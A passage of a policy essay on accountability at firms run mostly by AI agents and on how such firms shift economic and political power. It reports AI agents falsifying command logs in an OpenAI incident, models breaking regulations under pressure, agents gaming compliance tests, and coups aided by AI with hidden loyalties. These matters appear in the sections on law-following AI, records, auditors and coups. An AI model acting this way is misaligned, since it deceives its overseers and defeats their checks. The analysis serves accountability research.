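The exemption from the Whistleblower Directive affects accountability most directly. People who work for a smaller company, or for its suppliers, can still report to a public authority and are protected against retaliation. A technician at the lens laboratory could therefore report the backdated certificate. But the founder wouldn't have to provide an internal reporting channel, and one that led to the founder would be useless. The directive lets companies have an outside firm run the channel, which would suit a tiny company better.

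Sales are a better guide than headcount to whether a company can afford such duties, though they can overstate what a wholesaler with thin margins can afford. The number of users indicates how many people a company could harm, at least online. A threshold based on training compute would cover the developers of powerful models but not companies that rent AI agents, however many they run. Lawmakers could require a reporting channel at any company with at least 50 workers or a certain level of sales, so that only companies small by both measures would be exempt.

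Changing the threshold doesn't help if the duty only works with a large staff. A 2025 California law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it adds duties for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. One of the added duties is to give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report them. A ten-person developer that met both thresholds would have to do this, but if only two employees did safety work, the founder could easily guess who had sent a report.

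### When the only director is also the only employee

Delaware law requires directors to monitor their company. This is called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system that brings problems to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore the problems it reveals. A claimant must prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness.

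In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued after three people died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about food safety, although managers had received warnings. Delaware's Supreme Court held that these allegations were enough for the claim to proceed.

In the spectacle company, the reporting system would run from the AI agents to the founder. A daily summary of complaints might be enough to satisfy the first part of the duty. The system could also make a breach of the second part easier to prove, because a log would record when the warning about the lenses reached the founder, whereas directors of a large company can often say that nobody told them.

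It is harder to say who would sue. Directors owe this duty to the company, and shareholders normally bring the claim on its behalf, but here the founder is the only shareholder. If a Delaware corporation becomes insolvent, its creditors or a bankruptcy trustee can bring the claim. Those creditors would include injured customers whom the company owes damages.

A founder who chose an LLC could avoid most of this. The operating agreement can remove fiduciary duties altogether, and creditors can't sue on an LLC's behalf. But if the founder of a corporation sold even 1% of the shares to an investor, that investor would have the right to sue while the company was still in business.

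### AI agents designed to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law. They argue that agents in high-stakes work, such as government, should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. Earlier proposals mostly involved translating a few rules into code, but AI models can now read laws as written, so they think agents could follow many more. They also want the law to place duties directly on AI agents.

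This would suit a very small company, because the check would come with the software and wouldn't depend on whom the founder hired. The model's ignorance of the law doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because in 96% of the violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the model mentioned the regulation and recommended an uncertified supplier anyway.

Telling the models to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, helped some much more than others. It raised compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast but only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash, averaged over nine kinds of pressure from employees. Under a tight deadline, only one of the twelve models recovered fully. So an instruction is not enough, and developers would have to train the models to obey the law.

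A law-following AI agent would also have to look for the facts that make an act illegal. Hui and colleagues examined 100 cases in which an AI agent had chosen a copyrighted picture, and in about 45 of them the agent had never opened the file that contained the copyright notice. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested six AI agents on websites that banned automated copying. When the agents were not told whether to respect the bans, they did so less than 5% of the time.

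Obeying the letter of the law may not be enough. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment in which an AI system knows every law and has the goal of "maximum profit legally". Such a system might find loopholes that people would never notice. The article favors AI agents that treat the law as binding in itself, but warns that AI agents tend to game whatever test developers use to measure this.

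A more immediate problem is that founders can choose which models to use. As long as some capable models aren't trained to follow the law, a founder who wants to break it can download one. Law-following AI would then mostly restrain people who hadn't planned to break the law. That would still be useful, because many violations probably begin with a deadline or a vague instruction to cut costs.

### Records in place of witnesses

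If the founder's AI agents deleted the complaints, a court would have to rely on records. Software can make these hard to alter by including in each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its code, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The founder could still rebuild the whole chain, so the company has to send the latest code to an outsider, such as its insurer, every hour or so. Anyone can then check whether the earlier entries have changed.

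A tamper-proof log protects an entry only from the moment someone writes it. In the OpenAI incident, some AI agents worked out how to make the record show one command while a different one ran. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the examples it saw were small. A tamper-proof log would have preserved the false entries. The steps the AI agents took to set up the trick were still visible, so a careful reader might have noticed it. A company can also compare its log with records it doesn't control, such as the bank's list of payments or the laboratory's emails.

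The founder could also keep the worst orders out of the log by giving them by telephone, or to an AI agent that isn't connected to it. An employee who overheard such an order might come forward years later, whereas a log is useful only if someone thinks to look at it and has the right to.

### Outside auditors

Ordinary financial audits are mainly meant to check whether accounts are accurate, and they rarely uncover fraud. In ACFE's study, 83% of organisations had outside audits of their accounts, but these audits were the first to detect only 2% or 3% of the frauds. Surprise audits look more promising. Where organisations used them, the typical fraud lasted 8 months instead of 16 and cost half as much, though these organisations were probably more careful in other ways too. Only 16% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees used surprise audits.

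At a company run by AI agents, an auditor could test the agents as well as read the financial accounts. The auditor could send them 300 unlawful orders through the founder's own account. If the agents refused every one, the true rate at which they obey such orders would probably be below 1%. Like an insurer, the auditor would have to repeat the test after each change and disguise it well enough that the agents didn't recognise it and behave better.

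METR's investigation shows how much an outside investigator depends on the company's cooperation. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI agreed on the questions with them and could remove confidential information from the report. They received more than a thousand transcripts, far too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, was also one of the models in the test. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators had influenced some decisions about the report.

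The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. At a company staffed only by its founder, an investigator would have even less information, because there would be no other employees to interview.

Six companies have promised the White House that they will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters named them on 3 December as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. The promises are voluntary, and their effect will depend on whether the auditors can see unreleased models, choose their own questions and publish findings the company dislikes.

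These are all large companies, and the promises don't extend to the small firms that rent their AI agents. An audit of OpenAI might establish that a model usually refuses to destroy evidence, but it wouldn't reveal what instructions the spectacle seller had given the model. A bank, an insurer or a large customer could require the seller to have its own audit. British company law might already require an audit of the seller's accounts, because a company usually loses the small-company exemption from audit if it exceeds two of three limits, on sales, assets and employees. A company with ten employees and very high sales would normally exceed the limits on sales and assets.

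## What firms with few workers do to economic and political power

Employers have to take an employee's refusal seriously because they need the work. The same need lets workers hold out for higher pay, and several writers argue that it also gives governments a reason to build schools and let people vote. If these writers are right, companies that need hardly any workers could change who holds power in a country, even if the companies all obey the law.

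### The argument from dependence

The argument has four premises:

1. Company owners and governments depend on many people's work.
2. That dependence gives workers bargaining power and a political voice.
3. AI agents reduce the dependence.
4. Nothing else takes its place.

If all four are true, workers will have less bargaining power and less political voice than they would have had without AI agents. They may still have some of both, may not be poor, and may later regain what they lost. People can lose bargaining power at work and still keep the vote, so how much political voice they lose depends largely on how much of it came from their work.

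*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest version of this argument. People influence economies and governments by voting, striking or boycotting, but the paper argues that they have a greater, less visible influence because neither can run without them, so both have to serve them reasonably well. AI could weaken this influence without anyone planning it. Each company would hand work to AI because its competitors had, and governments would do the same to keep up with rival states. People might grow richer while controlling less and less of the economy, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities. Even owners might lose control, because decisions could pass to the AI systems.

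Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect the people at the top to stay in charge, at least for a while. They describe a large company that first stops hiring graduates, then lays off staff from the bottom up until only the executives remain, and perhaps then replaces them too. Companies and states that earn their money without many workers would have little reason to invest in ordinary people. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

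Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a head of state, the leaders of an AI company or another small group could deliberately seize power. Such a group has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson and co-authors think AI could remove the need for this cooperation if it were loyal to one leader, if someone had hidden a loyalty in systems that others relied on, or if only a few people had access to the most capable models.

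Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 60%. Real plotters pick people who are loyal or afraid, so these figures only illustrate how quickly protection shrinks when a plot needs fewer people. This version of the argument also requires much less automation than the others, because it could apply while most people still have jobs, as long as the army or a leading AI company no longer needs many people.

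### When workers have leverage

Employees have sometimes changed a company's decisions. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had overridden the board responsible for holding the chief executive to account, so workers' leverage doesn't always make a company more accountable.

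Workers' leverage depends on how hard they are to replace. In 1981 the US government dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers and kept many flights going with supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined the strike. The country still needed air traffic control, but it could manage without those particular controllers. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government and kept the contract. Google had been cutting jobs for more than a year by then, which may have weakened the employees' leverage, but the protest was also much smaller than the one in 2018.

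Many people had little bargaining power before AI agents existed. In 2022 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned of a "Turing trap", in which machines that substitute for workers leave them dependent on whoever controls the technology. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) asks in reply whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power now, and objects that talk of a trap obscures the possibility of democratic control over technology. A warehouse worker whom Amazon could replace in a week has the same vote as an engineer who is hard to replace. This suggests that a person's political voice doesn't depend closely on their value to an employer, although it may still depend on governments needing workers and taxpayers as a group.

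Workers can have less power when a firm has few employees, even if the business depends on just as many people. Medvi probably relied on hundreds of clinicians and other staff, but they worked for or through its suppliers. Those who wanted better pay would have had to bargain with a supplier, and any who were independent contractors had no right under US labour law to bargain collectively. So outsourcing may explain part of what looks like AI's effect on workers' power.

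### States that don't need their citizens' taxes

Countries that live off oil are the best available evidence of what governments do when they don't need most people's work. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, using research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 but were still at 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

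Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones. They are more hopeful about democracies, citing a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person.

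Even the resource curse is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began in about the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenue that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil wealth harms democracy when rulers control the money.

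The comparison may understate the danger, because oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, and they know that the oil may run out. But few of the worst cases were democracies when the oil money arrived, so the danger to established democracies may be smaller than the comparison suggests. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. A large rise in the corporate tax share would be a sign that governments were coming to depend on companies more than on workers.

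### Past automation and the last few workers

Earlier machines didn't end workers' influence. Knitting frames ruined many British textile workers in the early nineteenth century, but over the next hundred years working men won the vote and unions gained legal protection, while factories employed more people than ever. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US income stayed near 60% for over a century, though in some industries it has fallen as sales moved to superstar firms. They argue that AI is different because earlier machines always left people something more complicated to do. For example, people using calculators still had to decide what to calculate.

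That is a forecast. So far, AI agents have done nearly all the office work in a few small businesses, most of which lost money, and studies have found little effect on total employment. The third premise is therefore true of some tasks and some junior jobs, but not yet of whole economies.

Automation can also give the remaining workers more leverage. Shipping containers eliminated most of the work of loading cargo by hand, but ports still couldn't run without the dockworkers who were left. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them on the US East and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years. The same could happen in a company where AI agents do 95% of the work but every order needs a pharmacist's signature. The pharmacists could stop all sales by striking, while a strike by a few of the clerks the agents replaced would have had little effect. But this leverage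 protects only the pharmacists, and a small group that can win high pay for itself may do nothing for everyone else's political voice.

### Whether AI favours central control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask who makes the decisions inside firms. They begin with Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that a central planner can't know everything that people on the spot know. A café manager, for example, knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Grossman and Hart's theory implies that if nobody can transfer that knowledge to headquarters, the manager should own the café's ovens, because ownership gives the manager an incentive to keep learning.

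AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways. It turns much local knowledge into data that headquarters can store, and it lets headquarters process far more data at once. Once knowledge can travel, central ownership is sure to produce more in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number that headquarters can coordinate. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by *λ*, and *α* is the fraction of the uncoordinated value that the manager could produce without headquarters. With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.5, central ownership is better if *λ* is above about 7.6 when headquarters can coordinate only 20 cafés. If AI lets headquarters coordinate all 100, that threshold falls to about 1.5. Central ownership may also be better at values somewhat below these thresholds. The model assumes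 that all the managers are alike.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, industries with more concentrated sales, and less freedom for local managers. Some of this happened with older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. The big chains had many advantages besides computers, so these figures are consistent with the theory but don't test it.

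Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local operators. In a franchise, the manual already sets out many of the local decisions, while headquarters has the hard-won skills in marketing and supply. If AI gave those skills to someone who runs one café, they could leave the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that their model allows this but still expect central control to prevail where the shops' decisions strongly affect one another.

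Cheap AI agents could also let many more people start firms. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on a product innovation task, and points to Shopify, which gives small online sellers tools that once only large companies had. The one-person billion-dollar company that Altman predicted could be a sign of either trend, since its owner would control a great deal but might have started with almost nothing.

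If millions of people can make a living from their own firms, fewer of them need an employer's goodwill. But AI agents have been poor at finding customers, so renting them doesn't yet give a person a business. Goldfarb also argues that the good outcome depends on competition between AI developers and on open models. Without those, the new owners would depend on an AI supplier instead of an employer.

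### Customers, competitors, courts and voters

Customers can still refuse to buy, and AI agents may help them get better prices. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which an AI that recommends products lowers a monopolist's price by biasing its advice. But this power depends on customers having money, and most people get theirs from work.

Suppose a country's income is $100 billion, of which $60 billion goes to wages and $40 billion to owners of capital. The less wealthy 90% of people get 60% of the wages and 10% of the capital income, or $40 billion in all. The economy then doubles in size while the wage share falls from 60% to 30%. With the same percentages of wages and capital income, these people now get $36 billion in wages and $14 billion from capital. Their income has risen by 25%, but their share of the country's income has fallen from 40% to 25%, so they have lost relative economic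 power because businesses have less reason to cater to them.

Competition protects customers better than it protects workers. A company that overcharges loses sales, but so does one that keeps people in jobs that AI agents do more cheaply. Courts can protect workers' legal rights, but they also protect an owner's right to replace workers.

Voters are a stronger check. Arbel and colleagues propose AI-run companies and count on voters to restrain them. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that elections could continue while giving voters less influence. Officials would rely on AI to write and interpret the laws, and a government with AI police would have less to fear from protests.

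Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only changes that reinforce one another and leave out the conflict one would expect when many people see their position getting worse. Jedlička argues that movements against AI could slow, divert or reverse its spread. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable, but it doesn't show that the people resisting would win. They would have the best chance while employers and governments still needed them, so the outcome may depend on whether they act before AI does most of the work.

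### Remedies and the premises they address

| Remedy | Premise it addresses | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Wider ownership of capital | Nothing else takes the place of work | People get income and votes from shares |
| Taxes on capital or profits | Nothing else takes the place of work | The government pays people from the proceeds |
| Taxes on AI use | AI agents reduce the dependence | People stay cheaper than AI for more tasks |
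| Competition law | Nothing else takes the place of work | Rivals limit what any one owner can do |
| Public access to AI | AI agents reduce the dependence | People stay productive by using AI themselves |

The Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58% of US families owned shares, directly or through funds and pension accounts. But the wealthiest tenth of households hold nearly nine-tenths of the total value. In the example above, the less wealthy 90% would have to own about 31% of the capital, instead of 10%, to keep their 40% share of income.

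Shares also give their owners income but much less control. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta with a small fraction of its stock, and people who own shares through a fund usually leave the voting to the fund's managers. Even large owners can lose power when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost influence to entrepreneurs.

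Taxes can raise the money without changing who owns what. Arbel and colleagues suggest that taxes might distort the behaviour of AI-run companies less than that of people, because an AI agent has no obvious reason to choose leisure over work. Its owner could still move the business abroad, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes and limits on AI to work only as stopgaps unless countries cooperate. They also warn that people who live on government payments are easier for the government to control. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the cut, though Alaskans could still vote against the people responsible.

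Competition law can block mergers or require companies to let customers take their data to a rival. These measures would stop a few owners from gaining all the power that workers lose, but they wouldn't return that power to workers, because ten competing companies may need as few workers as one monopoly does.

Drago and Laine mainly hope for public access to AI. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive now, and later to give each person an AI that serves only them. But a tool that helps an accountant can also record how the accountant works. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe AI systems that learn experts' methods from such records. A tool meant to keep people useful could therefore help replace them, so ownership of the records would matter.

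These remedies would do little against a sudden seizure of power. Davidson and co-authors recommend guarding against one with AI that refuses to help with a coup, inspections of AI systems for hidden loyalties, and rules that prevent any one person from having sole control of the most capable systems.

### Many small firms are harder to supervise

Spreading economic power can make accountability harder. Suppose a regulator that can carry out 500 inspections a year oversees 1,000 firms. It can visit each firm every two years, but if 10,000 one-person firms replace them, it can visit each only once every 20 years. The small firms would also fall below many legal thresholds, and more of them would have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. Goldfarb adds that wide access to powerful AI includes people who want to use it for cyberattacks or disinformation.

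Rules that improve accountability can also favour large firms. A $50,000 yearly audit would take half the profit of a firm that makes $100,000 a year, but only 0.05% of the profit of one that makes $100 million. If such audits were compulsory, some founders would sell to a larger competitor or never start a firm.

Regulators could instead supervise the few companies that supply the AI models, which would be cheaper than inspecting every customer. But a supplier that has to police its customers also gets to decide who can run a business, which adds to the power that competition law is supposed to limit. Open models avoid this problem because suppliers can't cut anyone off, but that also means they can't stop a dangerous user.

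A public register of owners, like the one that Arbel and colleagues propose for AI-run companies, would involve less of a trade-off. It costs a small firm very little and doesn't require the firm to grow or get a supplier's permission, yet an injured customer can use it to find out whom to sue. Insurance with premiums based on risk could then pay the customer. It would still cost a careful one-person firm more per sale than a large firm if the insurer had to test each firm's AI agents separately, but small firms that use the same agents could share some of the cost of testing.
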